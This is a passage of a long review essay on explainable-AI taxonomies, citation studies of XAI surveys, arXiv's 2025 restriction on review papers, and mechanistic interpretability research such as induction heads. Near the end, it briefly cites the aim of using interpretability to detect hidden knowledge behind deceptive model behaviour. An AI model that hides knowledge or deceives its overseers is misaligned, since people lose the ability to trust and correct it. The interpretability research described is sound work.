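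The team chose its categories first and then used the 40 reviews to fill them, so the reviews should not be counted as independent support for those categories. It took scope, problem type, input data, output format and the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods from Vilone and Longo, made model dependency a separate characteristic, and took model type from Guidotti and colleagues. Its twelve forms of explanation came from a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, who had extended the scheme of Guidotti and colleagues. The *Tertiary Review* also describes Vilone and Longo's work as an extension of that scheme, so several of its main sources have a common origin.

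The team crossed the twelve forms with the seven characteristics and marked 14 empty cells as open to research. Schwalbe and Finzel had hoped for this kind of use, but the gaps are uncertain. One was heatmaps for tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees, but during peer review the team found a recent paper that had already tried this. An empty cell may only mean that no review in the sample mentioned the combination, and even a real gap may not be worth filling. A filled cell is also weak evidence, since one reference was enough to fill it.

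### Signs of copying

Reviewers could have arrived at the same distinctions independently, since anyone comparing explanation methods is likely to notice that some need access to a model's internals and some do not. Two early papers show similar distinctions appearing under different names. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) matches Lipton's simulatability and decomposability to two levels of "global model interpretability" in a book by Christoph Molnar. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) adopts Lipton's main division and treats two branches from a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton as equivalent to it.

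In other cases, reviewers say they borrowed their categories. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) starts from the four problems set out by Guidotti and colleagues and reorganizes the taxonomy by data type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues credited Lipton for their levels of transparency and based their deep-learning taxonomy on one from an earlier survey, which they extended. Speith left a survey by Minh and colleagues out of one comparison because its taxonomy largely matched that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

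A change in a term's meaning can be better evidence of copying than the shared term itself. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to refer to training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept his example of a linear model's error surface, which concerns training, but defined the term as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from an input to an output. They also required that people be able to explore the model fully by mathematical analysis.

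*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency by how a model produces its output, and requires that the user be able to inspect this process by mathematical analysis. The review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defines it the same way, and both papers exclude very large sets of simple rules from simulatability. Belle and Papantonis probably took this version of the scheme from that review, or from a source the two papers shared, rather than directly from Lipton.

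Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also arranged Lipton's three properties in nested levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. Lipton had not ranked them this way. He thought choosing between linear and deep models often meant trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because linear models may need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a network that uses nearly raw data. Readers who know the terms only from the later survey would not learn about this trade-off.

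Reviews also borrowed figures from earlier work. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues based a diagram of interpretability against performance on one by David Gunning of DARPA, the US military research agency. They called their version tentative and wrote that complex models are not always more accurate. Speith found the same trade-off in several taxonomies and noted that Rudin disputes it. On the loan data described earlier, the short tree was only a few points behind the best models, a smaller gap than a reader might expect from a diagram in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises.

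Some of the repetition occurs simply because the same people keep writing reviews. Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) published another large survey of XAI and trustworthy AI. Their team included Guidotti from the 2018 survey and Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera from the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

### The case for common categories

Reviewers usually defend taxonomies as a help to newcomers, who face hundreds of new papers a year, and they also hope to establish a common vocabulary. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no consistency in how authors used terms such as "saliency map", "heatmap" and "attribution", and they thought researchers needed a shared concept of explainability before they could agree on how to measure it.

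Schwalbe and Finzel also argue that people need to know which properties a method can have before they can write requirements for one. Suppose a bank needs to explain one refusal made by a credit model whose vendor keeps the internals secret. It needs a post hoc, model-agnostic and local method, which rules out Grad-CAM and leaves LIME and SHAP. The categories narrow the bank's options, but they do not show which of the two tools describes the model more faithfully or which one the applicant would understand.

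Speith accepts that taxonomies are useful but thinks the existing ones may confuse the newcomers they are meant to help, partly because of their terminology. "Explanation by simplification" and "explaining with surrogates" refer to the same thing, although "simplification" could just as easily mean changing the original model. "Transparent" is also misleading, because a company could publish every weight of a deep network and still leave people unable to understand it.

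He also found contradictions between taxonomies with similar categories. For example, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both score the inputs of a neural network. One paper classified DeepLIFT as based on perturbation (changing the input) and integrated gradients as based on gradients. Another classified integrated gradients as based on perturbation and DeepLIFT as based on the model's structure.

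Speith objects to the structure of the mixed approach. A diagram that puts local explanation, visual explanation, feature relevance and simplification side by side suggests that a method belongs to only one of them, but LIME could plausibly belong to all four. Some mixed taxonomies also reserve local and visual explanations for model-agnostic methods, though many model-specific methods produce a visual explanation of a single prediction. Speith recommends the mixed approach to people new to XAI because papers that use it combine the main distinctions and cover many methods, but this advice is hard to reconcile with his warning that their diagrams mislead.

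His criticisms apply much more to the kinds of explanation than to the other three distinctions. These taxonomies give LIME several names, but the reviewers do not dispute that it is post hoc, local and model-agnostic. The simpler distinctions have some awkward cases, such as the decision tree that imitates a neural network. Some authors have proposed a "cohort" level between local and global, for explanations that cover a group of cases. But most of the confusion comes from putting a method's output, mechanism and scope at the same level of one taxonomy.

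Speith's own taxonomy avoids this by giving each of them a separate dimension and letting a method have more than one value. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a series of questions to help users choose one. He admits that the shared dimensions are mostly technical and may be of little use to, for example, psychologists, who might care more about how an explanation helps people understand. Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30 dimensions, which Speith considers too many for an overview.

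Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the older categories. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka fitted even mechanistic interpretability into them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts inherently interpretable models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, and it too defines algorithmic transparency by the path from input to output. In its experiments, it limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable, which fits Lipton's view that decision trees are not automatically interpretable.

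## Which reviews collect the citations, and who cites them

The reviews that spread these categories are also among the most cited works in XAI. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,521 documents found through OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. Together they have 187,648 citations, and only 119 of the documents are reviews.

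Most of their ten most-cited documents are well known. Of the others, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, by Montavon and colleagues (2018), is a tutorial. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and Anchors, from LIME's inventors, explains a prediction with a short rule instead of a list of scores.

| Work | Type | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Survey | 8,402 |
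| Rudin | Opinion | 8,270 |
| Adadi and Berrada | Survey | 5,507 |
| LIME | Method | 4,905 |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Survey | 4,500 |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Conceptual | 3,119 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Method | 2,904 |
| Montavon and colleagues | Tutorial | 2,655 |
| Linardatos and colleagues | Survey | 2,609 |
| Anchors | Method | 2,030 |

The five surveys and tutorials together have

8,402 + 5,507 + 4,500 + 2,655 + 2,609 = 23,673

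citations, out of 44,901 for the whole top ten, or about 53 percent. Rudin's paper and the one by Doshi-Velez and Kim have another 25 percent, which leaves 22 percent for the three methods.

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues has twelve authors, and all of them are among the 20 most cited. Barredo Arrieta has 8,437 citations, and only 35 of them are to his other paper in the set.

### Problems with the ranking

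The most obvious problem is that SHAP is missing. Shrinivasa and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" and "explainability". The title of the SHAP paper, "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", contains none of these terms, so the search may have missed it. LIME's title doesn't contain them either, so the search presumably matched its abstract or keywords.

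A search like this favours surveys because their titles tend to name the field. Three of the five surveys and tutorials in the top ten have a search phrase in their titles, while none of the three methods papers does. If SHAP had entered the list with as many citations as the leading survey, it would have replaced Anchors, and the surveys and tutorials' share of citations would have fallen from 53 to 46 percent.

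Some of the counts are also doubtful. The 4,500 citations to Guidotti and colleagues are to a copy in an Italian research institute's repository, not to the version published in the journal ACM Computing Surveys. LIME's 4,905 citations probably come from the record of its preprint. If they were to the conference version, the conference would rank fifth among the study's most-cited sources, but it is not in the top 20. Citations to the conference version may therefore be missing.

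The initial search returned exactly 3,000 documents, which looks more like a download limit than a real total. If there was a limit, the database's sort order partly determined which papers could make the list. The ranking is good evidence that a few surveys have thousands of citations each, but it can't show whether they have more than the papers on the most popular methods.

### What XAI papers themselves cite

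OpenAlex counts citations from any paper on any subject. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, looked instead at what XAI papers cite, using a collection assembled in five steps:

1. Search the database Semantic Scholar for papers with at least two of 20 terms in the title or abstract (3,101 papers).
2. Add papers from reading lists that other researchers had compiled (766).
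3. Take the 2,000 works that these papers cited most and pick out the XAI papers by hand (648).
4. Follow the references and citations of every paper, keep those with two of the terms, and repeat until nothing new appears (709).
5. Remove mistakes (25).

This left 5,199 papers. The third step matters most for comparison with the OpenAlex study, because it could bring in influential papers that don't use the field's usual terms.

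The computer science papers in the collection cited LIME most often. It received 1.4 percent of their citations to computer science, and SHAP was second with 1.0 percent. The other eight works in the top ten are six methods and two conceptual papers, one by Doshi-Velez and Kim and the other by Miller, so the list includes no taxonomy surveys.

These are percentages of citations, not of papers. If a typical XAI paper cites 40 works in computer science, LIME's 1.4 percent amounts to 0.56 citations per paper, so more than half of the papers cite it. On the same assumption, about one paper in six cites the tenth work on the list, which has 0.4 percent. A survey could therefore be cited fairly often in these papers and still miss the top ten.

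Surveys also had less time to gain citations. Jacovi finished collecting data in December 2022, and papers written before 2018 could not cite the early surveys. This is only part of the explanation, since SHAP and both conceptual papers date from 2017, one year before the surveys by Guidotti and colleagues and by Adadi and Berrada.

A survey may also be missing because Semantic Scholar put it in the wrong field. Its field labels are unreliable. For example, Jacovi's list of psychology papers includes one on gradient-based attribution for deep networks.

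Even so, the two datasets differ a great deal. In OpenAlex, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have 1.7 times as many citations as LIME. In Jacovi's collection, no computer science survey can have much more than a third as many as LIME. OpenAlex probably undercounts LIME's citations, which explains some of this gap, and its later data may explain more. But we would also expect a gap if XAI researchers mostly cite methods while other people cite the surveys.

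### How search terms draw the boundary

Who counts as an XAI researcher depends heavily on how the literature is searched. In *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field*, Alonso and colleagues (2018) searched the database Scopus in October 2017 for titles and keywords containing some form of "interpretable", "comprehensible", "understandable", "explainable" or "self-explanatory". They found 3,737 publications after limiting the results to computer science, mathematics and engineering since 2000.

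Of these, 1,054 also matched "fuzz", for fuzzy logic, or 28 percent, which they describe as about one third. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, so a rule about "high income" needs no sharp cut-off. Researchers in that area had been studying whether people could understand such rules since about 1999.

The resulting field was very different from the one in later studies. Its most cited work was also a review, but of ways to design interpretable fuzzy systems. The second most cited was a study of a computer tutor that used self-explanation to help students learn, which presumably matched the search because of the word "self-explanation". The leading author was Francisco Herrera, who later co-wrote the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

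| Study | Database and end date | What a paper needed | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues | Scopus, 2017 | One of five word stems in the title or keywords | 3,737 |
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar, 2022 | Usually two of 20 terms in the title or abstract | 5,199 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex, 2025 | One of a few phrases in the title, abstract or keywords | 1,521 |

The most recent study has the fewest papers, even though the field had grown enormously. Shrinivasa and colleagues mention two other bibliometric studies, one with 4,781 publications from Scopus and one with 13,961 from Web of Science. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's narrower search found almost no papers for 2017, when Alonso and colleagues thought the literature numbered in the thousands.

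Jacovi's 20 terms include "feature attribution", "saliency", "local explanation" and "global explanation", but none for circuits. A paper whose abstract mentions "mechanistic interpretability" and none of the other terms matches only "interpretability", so the automatic search would reject it. It could still be included through a reading list or as one of the 2,000 most-cited works. Jacovi acknowledges a bias towards computer science, influential papers and papers whose authors describe them with the chosen keywords.

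Several of these terms are also categories in the taxonomies. A researcher who learned the term "local explanation" from a survey and used it in an abstract was more likely to have the paper included in the collection than someone who studied the same problem under another name. If surveys standardised the field's vocabulary, they also helped determine which papers later bibliometric studies counted as XAI.

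### Newcomers and applied fields

Surveys may get many of their citations from newcomers and applied researchers, such as a medical team that needs one reference for the whole subject. The citation totals give this some indirect support. Even if every other document in the OpenAlex set cited the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, more than 80 percent of its 8,402 citations would come from outside the set. But those could include citations from thousands of XAI papers that the search missed. The Web of Science set, with 13,961 publications, is large enough to contain all the citing papers.

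Many potential readers were outside computer science. Jacovi found especially large growth in XAI research outside the field in 2016, 2018 and 2021, with the number of medical XAI papers rising exponentially. Medical XAI papers cited computer science XAI papers much more often than computer science XAI papers cited them.

Jacovi's list of the computer science XAI papers most cited from outside computer science is a more direct test of the idea, and it doesn't support it. The list has no taxonomy survey either. It consists mostly of statistical work, such as a paper on influential observations in linear regression and several on measuring variable importance. The top ten also includes a paper on explaining tree models and one on the different meanings of opacity in machine learning.

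However, LIME and the original SHAP paper are missing from this list too. Some of the statistical papers had been collecting citations for decades, while the surveys were at most about five years old. The list is therefore weak evidence of whether a doctor who started using XAI in 2021 would have cited a survey or a method.

Neither study separates newcomers from experienced XAI authors. Jacovi's collection is public, though, and records each paper's authors, year, field and references, so someone could use it for a better test:

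1. Find each author's first XAI paper in the collection.
2. Compare how often first papers and later papers cite the main surveys, and do the same for LIME and SHAP.
3. Compare only papers from the same year, because recent papers have more surveys to choose from.
4. Repeat the comparison within each field, to separate being new to XAI from working in medicine or law.

The idea would look much stronger if newcomers cited surveys more often than everyone else but cited methods at the same rate. If they cited both more often, they might just be writing longer introductions.

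The subjects of the citing papers would also help show how the surveys are used. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) group the same set of papers twice, once by shared references and once by shared terms. They call it "branching" when papers share a base of references but differ in topic. If the papers that relied on the XAI surveys were about cancer scans, credit and network security, the surveys would probably be serving as a general introduction. If the papers also shared a topic, the surveys would look more like the foundation of a specialty.

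### What a citation to a survey can mean

Citation counts don't show how heavily authors rely on the surveys they cite. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, relied on surveys for almost everything. They collected 58 papers, 50 of them surveys, and extracted the open problems that each one described. A call for more formal definitions and measures appeared in 23 of the papers. Saeed and Omlin also compared how three of the papers defined explainability and interpretability, found that the definitions disagreed, and wrote their own.

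At the other extreme, Shrinivasa and colleagues cite the surveys by Adadi and Berrada and by Guidotti and colleagues in their introduction to support the statement that XAI improves transparency, trust and accountability by explaining model predictions to people. Hundreds of other papers could have supported it. They also cite Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as an example of the qualitative reviews that made a quantitative study necessary. These citations add to the surveys' totals, but removing them would not change the data or methods of Shrinivasa and colleagues' study.

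Many citations probably fall between these extremes. The *Tertiary Review*, for example, borrows categories that shaped how it is organized. A paper may also cite a survey instead of the individual methods the survey covers.

New surveys usually cite older ones, but these citations can make up only a small share of the totals unless there are far more XAI surveys than the OpenAlex study found. Even if all 119 reviews in that study cited Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, they would supply only 1.4 percent of that paper's citations, and it would take about 840 reviews to supply a tenth. Neither Jacovi nor Shrinivasa and colleagues read a random sample of the citing sentences, which would be needed to find out how common courtesy citations are.

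### More surveys, and arXiv's new rule

The number of XAI surveys rose quickly. Saeed and Omlin selected 4 papers from 2017, 12 from 2018, 10 from 2019 and 22 from 2020, and had already found 10 from 2021 by their last search on 16 February. These figures are approximate because they include eight papers that weren't surveys and leave out surveys that discussed no challenges or research directions.

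*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* reports 10,063 computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy" in their titles, and the number increased every year. Many of these surveys probably repeat each other. In a sample of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic, any two shared 60 to 70 percent of their references on average. The paper treats this overlap as a possible sign of AI-generated text, but careful authors writing about the same topic will also cite many of the same works.

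arXiv announced its peer-review requirement for computer science reviews on 31 October 2025. Under *Attention Authors*, position papers, which argue for an opinion, must meet it too. arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, according to 404 Media. For authors it was a real change, because moderators had previously been able to accept such papers at their own discretion, as the HKUST Library in Hong Kong explains.

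A rule like this would have affected some of the XAI literature. Twelve of the 58 papers in Saeed and Omlin's selection were arXiv papers rather than journal articles, conference papers or books. Rudin's opinion paper circulated as a preprint before its journal version. Under the rule, a paper like hers would probably need a journal's acceptance before it could appear on arXiv, and early readers would have to find it elsewhere.

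arXiv gave no figures to show that language models had written more of the reviews than of other papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this with a method that estimates the share of machine-written papers from the adjectives they use. They estimated that language models had generated 21.4 percent of computer science reviews from 2023 to 2025, compared with 14.0 percent of other papers. The method had wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of reviews from before ChatGPT and only 1.9 percent of other papers, so they corrected for this difference. A commercial detector that made no such errors on the older papers also gave higher rates for reviews.

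Restricting reviews deals with only a small part of arXiv's problem with machine-generated papers. Reviews are a small share of submissions, and Elazar and Antoniak estimated that the other submissions included almost six times as many machine-generated papers as the reviews did.

Elazar and Antoniak also found that the rule would affect some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2 percent of papers in the category Computers and Society and 23.3 percent in human-computer interaction, but only 5.7 percent in machine learning and 2.4 percent in computer vision. XAI researchers publish in all of these areas, so the rule will probably delay more work on the social and legal aspects of explanation than on new attribution methods. However, Elazar and Antoniak classified papers by title and abstract, and arXiv's moderators may classify some of them differently.

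Total submissions to arXiv kept rising after it restricted reviews. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. On 1 October 2026, arXiv updated its limit on how quickly people can submit papers. The updated limit applies to both original research and reviews in every category.

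## Where research on model internals fits in these categories

The two methods that XAI papers cite most, LIME and SHAP, are attribution methods, which score the parts of an input but don't show what happens inside the model. One possible reason for their popularity is that the standard taxonomies led researchers to favour attribution over the study of model internals. If so, the taxonomies should lack a suitable category for work on internals, the surveys should cover it only briefly, and attribution should have become more popular after the early surveys appeared.

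### One attribution score and one circuit

Suppose a language model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and gives "sat" an 80 percent chance of coming next. A simple form of attribution deletes each earlier word in turn and records how far this probability falls:

score of a word = p("sat", given the whole text) − p("sat", given the text without that word)

If removing the first "sat" lowers the probability from 80 percent to 10 percent, that word scores 0.70. If removing "mat" lowers it only to 78 percent, "mat" scores 0.02. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call this a perturbation method. Other attribution methods use gradients, rules for passing scores back through the network, or a surrogate model like LIME's, but they too usually produce scores for a single prediction.

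The scores show that the model depended on the first "sat", but not how it found that word among the others or whether it would do the same with a sentence about a dog.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how the pattern-completing circuit mentioned earlier works. It is made of attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Two heads in different layers work together:

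1. The first head copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of the first "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the second head searches for a position that records "cat" as the previous word, and finds the first "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat", which makes the model more likely to output it next.

The second head is called the induction head. If "cat" is A and "sat" is B, the circuit turns "ABA" into "ABAB". The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), which it can't have memorised.

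| | Attribution score | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One text and the model's predictions for it, often with altered copies | The model's weights or internal activity on many texts |
| What comes out | A number for each word | An account of which components do what, and in what order |
| What would show it wrong | Other changes to the text have effects that the scores don't predict | The ability survives without the heads, or appears in a model that can't form them |

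The attribution score almost certainly records the effect of deleting a word correctly, but it can misrepresent what the model relied on. If replacing words instead of deleting them gave a very different ranking, the original scores would partly reflect the choice to delete.

Olsson and colleagues tested the circuit more directly. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it processes more of it. They examined 34 models during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time switching off an attention head and measuring what changed. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

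They also changed the design of some models. A model with one attention layer can't normally form an induction head, because the circuit needs one head to act after another. Each head finds positions by their "keys", so the team let it blend the key at each position with the one before:

new key at position j = w × key at j + (1 − w) × key at j − 1

The model learns the weight w, between 0 and 1. The blended key carries the information that the first head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models showed much more in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The hypothesis would have looked much weaker if the one-layer models hadn't improved.

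More recent papers report similar tests. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on an artificial sequence task. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than it had with them on, but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified task, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the text's length. An experiment could test this by checking whether doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the time, as it should.

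Circuit analysis and attribution methods can both be causal, because switching off an attention head and deleting a word from the input are both interventions. The two approaches differ in where the researcher intervenes and how far the resulting claim extends.

### The circuit in the standard categories

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, classify mechanistic interpretability as global, post hoc, model-specific and white-box. The last term means that it needs access to a model's internals. The first three come from the distinctions that most XAI reviews share, so the taxonomies did have a place for circuits. But three of the four labels fit induction heads only loosely:

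- Global: the rule applies to many inputs, but it describes one ability and not the whole model.
- Post hoc: much of the evidence comes from watching the heads form during training or from changing the model's design beforehand. Zhao and colleagues themselves devote a section to how abilities develop during training.
- Model-specific: Zhao and colleagues reason that each language model needs its own tailored analysis. However, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of many sizes using the same test.

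The white-box label fits well but adds little, since nearly every method that needs a model's internals is also model-specific. Grad-CAM, the image method described earlier, is post hoc, model-specific and white-box, as a circuit is. In this scheme the two differ only in that Grad-CAM is local in scope, although Grad-CAM produces a coloured map and a circuit gives an account of a computation.

The labels also don't show whether anyone tested a causal claim. Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads provide most in-context learning. They rate the evidence for this as strong and causal in small models made only of attention layers, but medium and correlational in large models. The claims about small and large models would get the same four labels.

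The evidence for large models is mainly about timing. Induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window. Before that window, the models' prediction error was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, so the correct token typically received about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

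Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two changes could share a cause. The models might have learned at that point to combine their layers, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so it couldn't rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues discuss such problems as research challenges, not as part of the classification. They note that researchers have no known correct answer to check a proposed circuit against. Networks trained on the same simple arithmetic task can learn different circuits for it.

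Calderon and Reichart's scheme describes research on model internals more fully because it classifies methods by the part of the system they explain: the path from input to output, from input to an internal state, or from one internal component to another. Research on circuits belongs to the last group. Calderon and Reichart also record whether a method uses causal techniques, but they leave this out of their main table because it varies between methods of the same type.

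Reviews usually treat LIME as model-agnostic, but Calderon and Reichart count it as model-specific because its surrogate is fitted to one particular model. Even this distinction, the simplest one the reviews share, depends on how a reviewer defines access.

### How much room the surveys gave to internals

Early reviews covered model internals, though often under headings that don't mention them. The closest heading in Lipton's paper is "visualization". In the review by Guidotti and colleagues, it is "inspection", which covers about a quarter of the methods in their main table but also includes plots that can be made without looking inside the model.

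*Explaining Explanations* (2018), the survey by Gilpin and colleagues, restates Guidotti's four problems and notes that most of the methods in Guidotti's survey had been applied to neural networks. A lack of networks to study therefore doesn't explain why internals received little space.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues gave the subject a clearer place in their secondary taxonomy, which covers deep learning, but their main taxonomy has no heading for internal representations.

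Some later surveys left out research on model internals by design. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) covers only local methods, because it is meant to help programmers and data scientists explain individual decisions. If mechanistic work is global, as Zhao and colleagues hold, this limit excludes it. The survey also selected papers partly by citation count, which favours methods that are already popular.

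The clearest complaint about missing coverage comes from Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of research on model internals (not to be confused with the 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI*). They list 18 earlier surveys and critiques, five of which they describe as critiques or position papers. They consider eight of the other 13 to be mostly or entirely about subjects outside their scope, such as feature attribution or models other than deep networks. Four more are narrower, with two covering only language models, one only convolutional networks and one only single neurons.

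This supports the idea that general surveys neglected internals, although Räuker and colleagues had an interest in showing a gap that their own survey would fill. They wrote it to organize a literature that had grown too quickly to sort thoroughly, and to propose directions for further work. They thought methods for studying internals were especially suited to guiding manual changes to a model, reverse engineering its solutions, and detecting hidden knowledge that might contribute to deceptive behaviour.

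Räuker and colleagues' survey covers more than 300 works and sorts methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Circuits are one of four topics under subnetworks. The survey then separates methods used during training from post hoc ones. They put this older distinction second because, for engineers, how a technique operates on a network usually matters more than when someone applies it.

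They also criticized the work they collected, calling interpretability research largely unproductive and noting that many successful circuit studies concerned toy models and required intensive work by experts. They left out input attribution, but made clear that they didn't consider it less valuable for safety. Similarly, omitting circuits from an attribution survey doesn't necessarily imply a low opinion of them.

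More recent surveys, such as the 2025 *Towards Transparent AI* and the one by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, give internals much more space. Zhao and colleagues explain that developers now need to align language models with human values, and that attribution reveals little about how a model reasons or what its many layers do. Neither reason depends on a change in the taxonomies.

### What about 2,000 papers on language explained

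Surveys show what reviewers noticed, which may differ from what researchers did. To study the latter, Calderon and Reichart collected papers from 2015 to 2024 on explaining models that process text:

1. They searched Semantic Scholar with phrases such as "NLP interpretability". They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one term for language processing and one for interpretability, which left 14,676.
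2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the titles and abstracts and judged which papers were relevant. This left 2,009.
3. The model labelled each paper's field, type of explanation and other properties. It answered three times, and the majority answer counted.
4. Calderon and Reichart examined 20 papers and wrote rules to correct common problems. One rule merged computer science with NLP.
5. One of them labelled another 100 papers by hand. The person and the model agreed on the type of explanation in 92 percent of cases, and on whether it was local or global in 81 percent.

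The table shows five of their categories. Probing means training a small model to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, in a network's internal activity.

| Type of explanation | NLP and computer science (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LIME and SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Explanations in ordinary language | 14.8% | 15.0% |
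| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Mechanistic | 11.2% | 1.8% |

Calderon and Reichart conclude that researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of internal components. Only nine papers there are mechanistic. Within NLP and computer science, the gap between research on internals and research on attribution is much smaller. Probing and mechanistic work together make up 22 percent of papers, compared with 37 percent for all attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. Mechanistic papers in NLP also averaged more citations than attribution papers (27.3 against 20.6), so NLP researchers were paying attention to them.

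Attribution was already popular in NLP before the surveys of 2018 and 2019, so their taxonomies can't have created the preference for it. Its share of NLP papers fell from about 45 percent in 2017 to about 30 percent in 2024. The 2017 figure probably rests on far fewer papers, and the surveys might have slowed the decline.

Attribution lost much of its share to explanations in ordinary language, which rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. Large language models seem to account for much of this change. Among NLP papers from 2023 and 2024, 31 percent of those that used a large language model studied such explanations, compared with 11 percent of the rest. Mechanistic research was also more common in the papers that used large language models, at 15 percent compared with 11 percent. Outside NLP, the mechanistic share stayed below 3 percent whether or not papers used a large language model.

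Zhao and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the reasoning abilities of language models make traditional XAI methods obsolete. Nineteen percent of those recent NLP papers with large language models still used feature attribution, not counting LIME and SHAP.

A paper labeled mechanistic doesn't necessarily include a causal test. Only 5.2 percent of the NLP papers, or about 78, mentioned causal methods in their abstracts. Even if all of those were mechanistic, about 89 of the 167 mechanistic papers didn't mention them. Some of these may still have run ablations without describing them in the abstract.

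When the language model couldn't tell whether a paper's explanations were local or global, a rule classified mechanistic papers as global and attribution papers as local. The figures are therefore not independent evidence that these types of work differ in scope.

Second, the search depended on the vocabulary of the abstracts. The abstract of Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads refers to "transformer models" but contains no term from either required list, so the filter would have rejected the paper. Mechanistic researchers also published many results on blogs and forums in those years. The true mechanistic share was probably higher than 11 percent, though it is hard to say by how much.

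### The complaint that XAI missed the whole

Two philosophical papers criticise XAI's general strategy, not just the balance of methods. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call that strategy "divide and conquer". In this strategy, researchers develop many methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match the methods to the situations. Surveys help with the matching, and Kästner and Crook cite the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as an example.

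They argue that this can't explain how a trained system works as a whole, because each method captures one kind of information and the separate findings often remain unconnected. Without an account of how the parts work together, people will struggle to predict what the system does in new situations. Testing can't fully make up for this, since a complex system has far too many possible inputs.

Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified the apple as a phone. An attribution map could highlight the label but wouldn't explain why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. By studying the network's internals, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

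Kästner and Crook want explanations that are "holistic", which they distinguish from "global". A plot of how one feature affects a model's predictions counts as global in the usual taxonomies, but it shows almost nothing about how the model is organized. This is a sound criticism of the local-global distinction, which puts such a plot in the same category as a circuit. A reader would have to look elsewhere in the taxonomy to learn that the two have little in common.

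OpenAI's work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, has been offered as an example for the field to follow. The researchers found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. To check that the neurons weren't just detecting particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. Finally, in a more demanding test than most attribution results have faced, they set the weights of a blank network by hand to match their account of the circuit, and it responded to images much as the original did.

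*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) makes a similar case using three steps from the philosophy of science: break a system into parts, find which part performs which function, and rebuild the system from what was learned. It also cites an Anthropic study that decomposed the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

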